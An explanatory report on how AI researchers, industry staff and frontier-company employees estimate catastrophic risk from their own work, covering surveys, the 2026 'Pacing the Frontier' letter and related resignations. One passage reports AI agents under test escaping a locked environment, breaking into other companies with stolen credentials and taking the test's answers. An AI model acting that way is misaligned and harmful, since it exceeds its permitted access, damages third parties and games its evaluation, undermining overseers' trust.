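# How AI researchers assess the risk of their own work

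## What does it mean to assess the risk of one's own work?

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) assess the risk of their own work when they judge how much harm it may do, not counting the harm that rivals, misusers and other outside forces would do anyway. They supply much of the public evidence about how dangerous AI is. Journalists, legislators and survey researchers ask them how likely harm is, and their employers rely on their judgement when deciding whether to release a new system. They know things about the work that outsiders don't, but they also earn a salary and often hold shares, and they and their colleagues would all lose something if the work stopped.

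This report covers four overlapping groups of people. Academic researchers work at universities. Industry researchers work for businesses that develop or use AI, most of which are far behind the leading edge. Staff of frontier companies work for the few firms, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, that train the most capable general AI models. Safety staff try to prevent harm from AI, and work at frontier companies, universities or non-profits.

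These overlaps make survey results harder to interpret. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts and asked whether "academic", "industry" or "safety" best described their current work. A safety researcher at Anthropic could truthfully have chosen either "industry" or "safety". Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship in Cambridge, so we can learn little from their answers about safety staff at frontier companies. The 16% who chose "industry" could have worked almost anywhere in industry.

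### The catastrophe estimate

The most prominent number is the catastrophe estimate, often called p(doom), which is the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

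Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set that figure beside two others. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These estimates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that Amodei is more than twice as worried as Hubinger, his head of alignment science. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while Hinton's, as Axios reports it, has no time limit. Amodei's includes outcomes that many people might survive.

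Estimates also differ in which routes to disaster they include. According to Axios, "doom" covers people using AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, as well as AI systems slipping out of human control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, which an advanced system causes abruptly, from an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions worsen one another until society passes a point of no return. A researcher who counts only sudden takeovers may honestly give a low estimate that leaves out the slow damage her own product contributes to.

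The number also doesn't show how confident the person giving it is in the estimate. Axios notes that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside the lab hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

Researchers also assess ordinary harms. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the examples of models that offer bad health advice and models that assist suicide attempts. Such harms have already happened and leave records, so assessors can count them. They also tend to increase with the number of users, which makes them easier to attribute to a particular developer.

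### Total risk and own contribution

Someone who works on AI and worries about it can ask how likely a harm is from any source, how much her company adds to that likelihood, and how much her own job adds. Others often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The probability of a harm from all sources together is the total risk. The own contribution of a company or a person is the amount by which total risk would change if they stopped their work:

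own contribution = total risk if the work goes on − total risk if it stops

A positive result means that the work makes the harm more likely, and a negative one that it makes the harm less likely.

Two colleagues, Ruth and Omar, might both put the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% but disagree about whether their company adds to it. Ruth thinks the risk would be 10.5% if the company quit, because a less careful rival would take the lead, while Omar thinks it would be 9%. A reporter who asked each of them for a catastrophe estimate would record the same figure and miss the disagreement. A third person, Inge, might be far less worried about AI in general but think, like Omar, that the company makes things somewhat worse.

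| | Total risk if the company carries on | Total risk if it quits | Company's own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 10.5% | −0.5 points |
| Omar | 10% | 9% | +1 point |
| Inge | 2% | 1.5% | +0.5 points |

Inge's catastrophe estimate is a fifth of Ruth's, yet Inge judges her employer more harshly. So a person's catastrophe estimate does not show how dangerous they think their own work is. All the figures Axios collected are estimates of total risk.

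Real people argue both sides of this example, and Amodei takes Ruth's. In October 2026 he defended what he calls a "race to the top", the claim that his company's presence at the frontier lowers the risk. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's decisions to hold back its Mythos model for four months and to turn away firms under Chinese state control. Shaya Zarkesh, an early employee, once found that kind of reasoning persuasive. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) says the company was sincerely founded on the premise that the world would be better off if the people developing the technology understood its dangers and would make sacrifices to avoid them. Zarkesh left in part because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. He could change his mind about the company's own contribution without changing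 his estimate of total risk.

Omar's view also has a mechanism behind it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He says explicitly that the problem is not one particular company. But if he is right, each company also adds to the pressure on the others, and an honest estimate of the risk it contributes would have to include what it causes its rivals to do. That effect is very hard to estimate, and Ruth and Omar could disagree about it indefinitely even if both were careful.

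Companies' own contributions also need not add up to the total risk. Suppose three companies each run an independent 3.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is about 10% (1 − 0.965³). If one company quits, it falls to about 7% (1 − 0.965²), so each company's own contribution is about 3 percentage points. Now suppose instead that all three use the same method, which has a 10% chance of being fatally flawed, and that if it is flawed, one company using it is enough to cause the catastrophe. The total risk is again 10%, but it stays there if one company quits, because the other two still use the method. Each company can therefore correctly report an own contribution of zero, even though the three together create the entire risk.

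When companies test their models, they often measure marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to some baseline. The result depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, 2.9% with a rival's model and 3% with the new one, the new model adds 2 percentage points to the first baseline but only 0.1 to the second. The paper's review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

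According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, on the theory that total risk would hardly rise. The paper gives good reasons to doubt this theory. A company cannot easily measure what a rival's model can do or how well the rival protects it. The theory also fails for ordinary harms. If the amount of bad health advice grows with the number of users, a company that weakens its safeguards exposes its own users to more of it, whatever the rival has done.

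An individual's job is a separate matter again. Omar might believe that the company adds a point of risk and that his own work there, on detecting misbehaving models, takes a little away. An engineer whom the company could replace within a week might put her own contribution near zero while agreeing with Omar about the company. (Whether that would excuse her is a question for ethics and not for arithmetic.)

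For the same reason, a resignation is poor evidence of what someone thinks their contribution was. Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, though both think the danger is real. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out Coxon's reasons. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure on it, though not fake, and he objected to private companies deciding alone to take such a risk. Someone could make the second objection even if they believed their company lowered the risk, because they could still deny its right to impose the risk that remains.

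### Why insiders and outsiders may differ

If a survey finds that people who build AI estimate its risk differently from people who do not, at least five explanations are possible, and each predicts a different pattern.

1. Insiders may have better information, because they see unreleased models, test results and accidents. The gap should then be widest where a company holds unpublished evidence, and it should shrink when the company publishes.
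2. There may be a selection effect, a difference that arises from who joins, stays or answers and not from anyone changing their mind. The gap should then exist on the first day of the job.
3. Insiders may engage in motivated reasoning: they weigh the evidence, usually without noticing, so as to reach a conclusion they have an interest in. The gap should then open up after people join, and open furthest for those with the most to lose.
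4. The norms of the role may shape the answer, since people learn at work which dangers are theirs to look for and which belong to another department. Estimates should then follow duties, so that a safety researcher and a product engineer with the same employer, pay and access would still disagree.
5. Insiders may practise guarded reporting, and say less, or something other, than they believe. Their answers should then change when they can speak anonymously or after they have left.

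Some of these can raise insiders' estimates rather than lower them. Information can alarm or reassure insiders, depending on what they see. Selection can also work in either direction. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic staff, and its founding premise was bound to appeal to people who already feared the technology. A company that recruits this way may have staff with a high average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from the start. It is likely to filter out people who believe, as Omar does, that the company makes matters worse, because they have the least reason to apply.

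One form of guarded reporting is leaving things out. When Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, he said publicly that getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He shared his detailed criticisms with colleagues but left them out of his public account because he saw no compelling public interest in them. He was discussing publication, not extinction, but the case shows that a sincere public statement can be incomplete. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by a critic of the company, reports a less comfortable example. When the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September 2026 whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei reportedly changed the subject to whether Coxon's complaint had mainly concerned Anthropic. Amodei had given Axios his 25% estimate a year earlier.

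Some critics suspect instead that AI companies overstate the risk. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies fend off regulation by flooding the debate with potential future risks. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports a related suspicion, that talk of extinction makes the products seem all-powerful, along with Coxon's denial that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Hubinger's post drew the same charge because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The charge fits him badly, since he also wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which is an odd thing to tell prospective shareholders. Kayser-Bril's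 argument is harder to dismiss as an account of what companies choose to emphasise, and it gives a reason to treat high public estimates of risk with the same caution as low ones.

Motivated reasoning may not show up in the catastrophe estimate. An employee who wants to feel good about her job can believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that her company is the one handling it properly, which makes her job more important. Her bias would affect her estimate of how much the work changes the risk, which is the difference between the 10% and the 10.5%. A survey that collects only the first number will not detect this bias.

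## Do AI researchers in industry give lower risk estimates than academics?

AI researchers in industry and academia give about the same estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They disagree much more about whether companies will develop AI responsibly. Both findings cover industry as a whole, so they provide very little evidence about the staff of frontier companies.

### The extinction estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains the largest comparison. It is usually called the AI Impacts survey, after the Berkeley group where Grace works. In October 2023 the team wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They offered $50 for an anonymous questionnaire and described its topic only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views. Of the 18,459 people with working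 email addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered.

Respondents in academia and industry gave the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%. The team worded the extinction question three ways and showed each respondent at most one version. In the broadest version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

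For another question, respondents had to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity.

| Long-run outcome | Industry (median) | Academia (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
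| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

(The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Industry respondents assigned slightly more probability to good outcomes than academics did, and no less to bad ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that company employees play down the danger. It fits better with a selection effect, in which people who expect a lot from the technology go to work where they can build it.

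About 64% of respondents gave at least some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median estimates than those who took it in North America for both extremely good outcomes (15% against 10%) and extinction (10% against 5%). Extinction estimates therefore differed by region of study but not by type of employer. Region could also explain some of industry's greater optimism, since these comparisons are unadjusted and the industry and academic groups may differ in where their members studied.

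The survey is good evidence against a large gap between typical answers in industry and academia, but equal medians don't prove that the two groups think alike. People tend to give round numbers, so medians tend to land on 5% or 10%. Suppose that in industry 45% of respondents answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5% and 35% answer above it, while in academia the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. Both medians are 5%, even though academics are more likely to give a high estimate. In the survey, a minority gave very high answers, which raised the overall mean to more than three times the median. The survey is weak evidence about these most worried respondents, because the medians cannot show whether they work mainly in universities or in companies.

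Differences in who replied could also skew the comparison. Grace and colleagues used public information to compare 369 people who answered with 589 who did not. Industry researchers responded at only 61% of the base rate. If that base rate was the overall 15%, about 9% of them answered. The team found no sign of a strong bias, and only about a tenth of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the topic did not dominate. But public profiles don't reveal what nonrespondents believe. The missing industry researchers may have been busy, wary of their employer's rules or uninterested in talk of extinction, and each of these reasons would distort the result differently.

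### Trust in companies

Employer makes a bigger difference in Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, the Center surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who work on AI and had written for or spoken at one of 21 AI conferences. Some were academic meetings and others were business events such as the AI Summit New York. The response rate was 12%. Of the respondents, 66% worked at a college or university and 21% at a private company. Students made up 40% of the whole sample.

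| Share of experts who ... | University | Company | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 45% | 54% | 9 |
| have little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 |
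| expect AI to have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 |
| expect AI to have a negative effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 10% | 7 |
| expect AI to benefit them personally more than harm them | 75% | 80% | 5 |

All the gaps are in the expected direction, but the gap in confidence in companies is about twice the size of any other. The percentages imply about 670 university respondents and 210 from companies. If these were random samples, the true gap in confidence in companies would probably be between 13 and 29 points, and the true gap in expecting a positive effect between roughly 0 and 16. They are not random samples, and the Center warns that its expert results represent only the people who responded. The gap in expecting a positive effect is 8 points, the same size as the gap on government, where the Center calls the two groups' views similar.

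Among US adults, 59% had little or no confidence in companies, almost the same share as among university experts. But only 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% of university experts. University experts therefore shared much of the public's distrust of AI companies, while their views of the technology were similar to those of experts in industry. Company experts trusted companies more than the other two groups did, though nearly four in ten still lacked confidence. In a follow-up interview, one expert at a private company said that companies don't give responsibility enough weight when deciding what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

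Optimism differed much more between men and women than between experts at universities and companies. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, a gap of 27 points. Pew Research Center does not break the results down by gender and employer together. If the company group had a higher share of men, that could explain some or all of its extra optimism.

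### Why employer may predict trust better

The extinction question is about total risk, while a question about whether companies act responsibly is closer to being about how much respondents' own work contributes to it. Ruth and Omar would look identical in the AI Impacts data but might well answer the question about companies differently.

Motivated reasoning can leave a researcher's estimate of catastrophe unchanged, so its effect should appear in answers to the question about companies. Industry researchers and academics would then differ widely in how much they trust companies but little or not at all in their estimates of extinction risk, which is roughly what the surveys found.

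The gap could also have other explanations. Researchers who distrust companies have good reason to stay at or return to a university, so selection alone could produce it. Company staff may also know more, having seen reviews and safeguards that academics only read about. The Center questioned each person once, so its data cannot separate these explanations. That would require questioning the same people before they took a job in industry and again a few years later.

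Academic and industry researchers may have different companies in mind when asked about "U.S. companies." A university researcher may think of the few firms in the news, while someone who works on medical imaging at a small business may think of her own employer and its competitors. They could then give different answers even if they agreed about every particular company.

Part of the contrast may also come from how each survey measured opinion. Individual extinction estimates vary widely. On the broadest version of the AI Impacts question, the mean was 16.2% and the standard deviation was 23 percentage points. With that much variation, a true difference of two or three points between industry and academia would be hard to detect and might not show up in the medians at all. Answers can't vary as much when respondents choose from a few verbal options.

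The claim that employer predicts trust better than it predicts the extinction estimate is plausible but not established, because it depends on comparing two samples drawn in different years and by different methods. The best test would be to ask the same people both questions, which neither team reports doing. Pew Research Center came closest when it asked how likely AI is to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. A fifth of the experts thought this extremely or very likely, but the report gives the result only for experts as a whole.

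### Familiarity with safety research

Researchers' knowledge of safety research may matter more to their risk estimates than their employer does. Field asked experts how well they knew four ideas from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning, and had them rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name.

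Those who knew the idea better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. The gap was wider on the practical question of whether we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, which concerns how humans can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the others.

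Researchers in industry did not consistently rate the risks lower than academics did. Average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 in academia and 1.57 among safety researchers. But Field's printed averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people in industry, 55 in academia and 7 in safety, or 76 in total, far fewer than the headline figure of 111. With so few people, the difference of 0.3 between industry and academia has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way. The industry group was more cautious on some other statements, which is the kind of mixture chance produces. Its members disagreed more firmly than academics that safety work wastes time (1.86 against 2.29) and were slightly less confident that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI (2.71 against 2.93).

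The safety researchers' risk estimates do differ noticeably from the other researchers', even though there are so few safety researchers. But most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship, which people worried about AI are especially likely to seek out.

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. It is at least as plausible that people who are already worried read more about safety because they have more reason to. The safety researchers were both the best informed and the most concerned, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation between knowledge and concern.

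Field's survey also included a small experiment. Participants read a short passage, either a warning about advanced technology or, for comparison, a news article that did not mention human-level AI or extinction, and then rated the nine statements again. Their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect the warnings to have had more effect. However, a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this part of the questionnaire.

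The AI Impacts survey had a similar result with far more respondents. The median estimate of extinction risk was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues warn that this could be a selection effect, because concern may lead people to think more about the subject.

A second comparison in the same paper seems to contain a mistake. The paper reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But it also gives the first group's median answer as 5%, which is impossible if 71% of the group answered above 10%. The paper probably swapped the 71% with the 41% it reports for the share of the same group that gave *extremely good* outcomes more than a 10% chance. A figure of 41% would be consistent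 with the median, and with the 38% of all respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. It would also reduce the gap between the two groups from 37 points to 7.

### How much depends on the wording

These percentages also may not mean much, and some of the best evidence for this comes from the AI Impacts survey. A second version of its extinction question covered only extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. That is just one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the estimates should have been lower than for the broad version. They were higher, with a median of 10% instead of 5% and a mean of 19.4% instead of 16.2%. A different random group answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups were large enough (661 and 1,321 people) that chance is an unlikely explanation.

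Answers about timing were even less stable. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Some respondents named the year by which they thought an event had a given probability, and others gave a probability for a given year. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second.

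Grace and colleagues raise the objection themselves and cite an extreme case. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Someone who has just read the odds of a rare accident may realise how high a probability 5% is.

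They reply that something similar might affect AI researchers to some degree, but that expertise and quantitative training might limit the effect. They add that the respondents who had thought most about the risks gave higher numbers, so seeing more examples would be unlikely to make researchers' estimates fall sharply. They also note that the results were consistent, with a median of 5% for the broad question in both 2022 and 2023 and similar figures in industry and academia. They conclude that most AI researchers see more than a trivial risk.

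This reply is only partly convincing. The argument from people who had thought more is weaker once the misplaced figures are corrected, though the medians of 9% and 5% still support it. The consistency shows that similar people give similar answers to similar questions, but not how researchers would answer if they first saw a list of small probabilities, which is what changed the answers of Karger's graduates. The same test would be inexpensive to run on AI researchers.

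The problem is less serious for the comparison between employers. The team assigned the versions at random, so people in industry and academia saw the same mixture of wordings. The wording would distort the comparison only if the two groups reacted to it differently, for instance because one was more used to thinking about rare events. So a reader can distrust the 5% figure and still accept that typical answers in industry and academia are close.

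### The missing frontier companies

None of these surveys separates frontier companies from the rest of industry, so a researcher at OpenAI falls into the same category as someone who detects fraud for a bank. The surveys may also miss frontier staff in particular, because all three found participants mainly through lists of conference authors or speakers. Carlini complained that publishing had become considerably harder at Google DeepMind, and researchers whose employers hold back their papers drop off these lists, even though they may be working on the most advanced systems.

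A large survey still gives an imprecise estimate of what employees of frontier AI companies think if it includes only a few of them. Suppose a panel of several hundred experts includes nine such employees, and three of them say their company takes unacceptable risks. Even if the nine were a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all such employees who think so would run from about 7% to 70%, so the view could belong to a small fringe or a large majority. The other experts' answers don't narrow that range, because those experts work elsewhere.

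In an older survey, though, respondents were asked to name their organisation. In May 2021 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The average answer was about 21% among those who named OpenAI and 80% among those who named MIRI.

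Such a large difference between people in the same line of work suggests that "industry" and "academia" may be the wrong categories. An organisation's outlook, and the kind of person it attracts, could matter more than whether it is commercial. But the averages come from only 27 respondents who named an employer, spread over five organisations. Five of the 27 worked at MIRI, and nobody named DeepMind, although it had received the survey. The wording was a problem here too, as one respondent answered 50% but said the figure would be nearer 15% on a narrower reading of the question.

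All these results are also getting old. The answers to the AI Impacts survey date from 2023 and those to Pew Research Center's from 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since. Some of researchers' views can change quickly: between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The median extinction estimate did not change, so expecting powerful AI sooner does not necessarily lead researchers to think it more dangerous.

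## What do employees of frontier AI companies say about the danger?

Many employees of frontier companies have said publicly that AI could escape human control, and a few have said that it could kill everyone. We don't know how many of their colleagues agree, because nobody appears to have published a representative survey of frontier company employees. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the respondents were AI researchers in general.

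The closest thing to systematic evidence is 25 interviews conducted in August and September 2025. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that every participant from a frontier company described regular internal discussion of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and one participant suggested that a university group could lose its funding for raising it. The interviews are good evidence that frontier staff discuss this danger at work, but they don't show how likely the staff think it is.

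### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" that AI will then improve faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One such tool might let each company check that its rivals had slowed down.

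The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, a point the blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the full text. A policy specialist who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want the option of one (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the letter to a series of company announcements. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had learned to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed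 that AI agents it was testing had escaped a locked environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

The agents were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. Nolan reports that they found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, broke into Hugging Face with stolen credentials, and took the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training.

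The letter appeared a week after the breach, but the breach does not seem to have prompted it. The text does not mention the breach, and its subject is automated research, which Anthropic had already raised in June. The breach still probably won signatures, and a data engineer at Meta cited it as an "undeniable warning sign".

The letter also had support from management. Anthropic publicly endorsed it, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. OpenAI was more tentative, writing that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

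### How many signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, preserved a copy of the list from the first day. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously. By 2 August, when Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, described the letter, the total was 1,324.

On the evening of 28 July the AI researcher Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, divided the number of signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn:

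| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | about 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | about 10,500 | 350 |
| Google / DeepMind | 1.9% | about 10,200 | 199 |

These rates are rough. The headcount in the last row is far too small for all of Google and seems to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signatures include people from Google Cloud and hardware teams. The true rate at Google DeepMind is therefore probably below 1.9%. The rates also don't describe researchers alone, since both the signatories and the headcounts include recruiters and sales staff.

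Senior scientists were much more likely to sign than their colleagues. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief science officer of Anthropic. thezvi suspects that the organisers focused on prominent people. If so, the difference may partly reflect whom they personally asked to sign.

Anthropic's rate is three times OpenAI's. Its staff may be more worried, as the wide gap between organisations in the 2021 survey suggests, or they may have found it easier to sign something their chief executive had signed.

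### Why a signature is not a risk estimate

Three employees who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 60% could all sign the request, because preparing to slow down is a small burden compared with the harm of a catastrophe. A fourth, also at 60%, might refuse because she distrusts the US government or thinks the request is far too weak. Someone who counted signatures would therefore learn almost nothing about these employees' estimates.

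The letter's vague wording also makes it poor evidence of what its signatories believe. It opens by stating that AI could bring a dramatically better future but that this "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of MIRI objected that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that this sentence is a mild way to describe either. He added that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi replies that blunter language would have lost many signatures, and he may well be right.

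Seventy of the signatories left comments, and none put a number on the chance of catastrophe. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, wrote that building things smarter than humans when nobody knows how to control them is "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was "yet dangerous", though he thought automated research could make it so. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were most likely but the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. An anonymous Google employee wanted to put understanding before building "even if the risk is very low". Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe much more likely.

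The signatories also disagreed about the remedy. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but he signed because he would rather governments planned it carefully than improvised it in a crisis.

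People who think the risk is negligible had little reason to sign, so some employees at the companies probably hold milder views than any in the comments. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, spent years publicly rejecting the idea that AI threatens human existence. The list can't show how many employees agree with him.

### The September statements

Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, who had signed the letter, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on 8 September he said that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He thought many staff at OpenAI, where he had also worked, had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood it well but were racing to build the technology first because they believed that no one else would act responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that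 AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

Coxon thought Anthropic's employees understood the danger better than OpenAI's, but he still judged Anthropic irresponsible. If he is right, having worried employees is not enough to make a company careful. His comparison fits the signing rates, and few people can compare the two companies from the inside. But he had spent only about four months at Anthropic, too little time to see more than a few teams.

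Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon, gave an estimate of above 10% within a decade. He also wrote that "we" at Anthropic believe AI could kill all humans. That claim is much harder to check than his own estimate because it rests on his impression of his colleagues' beliefs, presumably formed mostly among people who work on alignment.

Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team that studies how to oversee AI, wrote in the same exchange that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). He added that many staff at AI developers "desperately want to slow down" (The Washington Times, 2026). He was writing in a personal capacity.

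Marks reports that senior staff worry the most, even though they usually hold the most shares and so have the strongest financial motive to believe the danger is small. They may worry more because they see more, including unreleased models. Anthropic's founding premise may also have attracted the most worried people first, or senior people may feel safer admitting to fear. Nobody has published figures that would confirm this pattern or distinguish between the explanations.

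A similar report from two years earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024), covers a study by Gladstone AI for the US State Department. Gladstone's researchers talked to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee feared that their company, which the researchers did not name, could not contain a human-level AI. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, said that those who follow the risks most closely, and are often the most knowledgeable, tend to be the most concerned. This is weaker support for Marks than it looks, because people who are already concerned have the most reason to follow the risks closely.

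### What the leaders have said

Few leaders of frontier companies have put a number on the risk. The best known is Dario Amodei's 2025 figure of 25%. Axios reports that Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has estimated the risk to be as high as 20%.

Altman has spoken about the danger for longer and less consistently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which he wrote in early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he urged the Senate to license AI developers. By 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records, his tone was more optimistic,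 and he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. In July 2026 he again said that the world might have to pace development. It is hard to tell from these statements how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, or whether his estimate ever changed.

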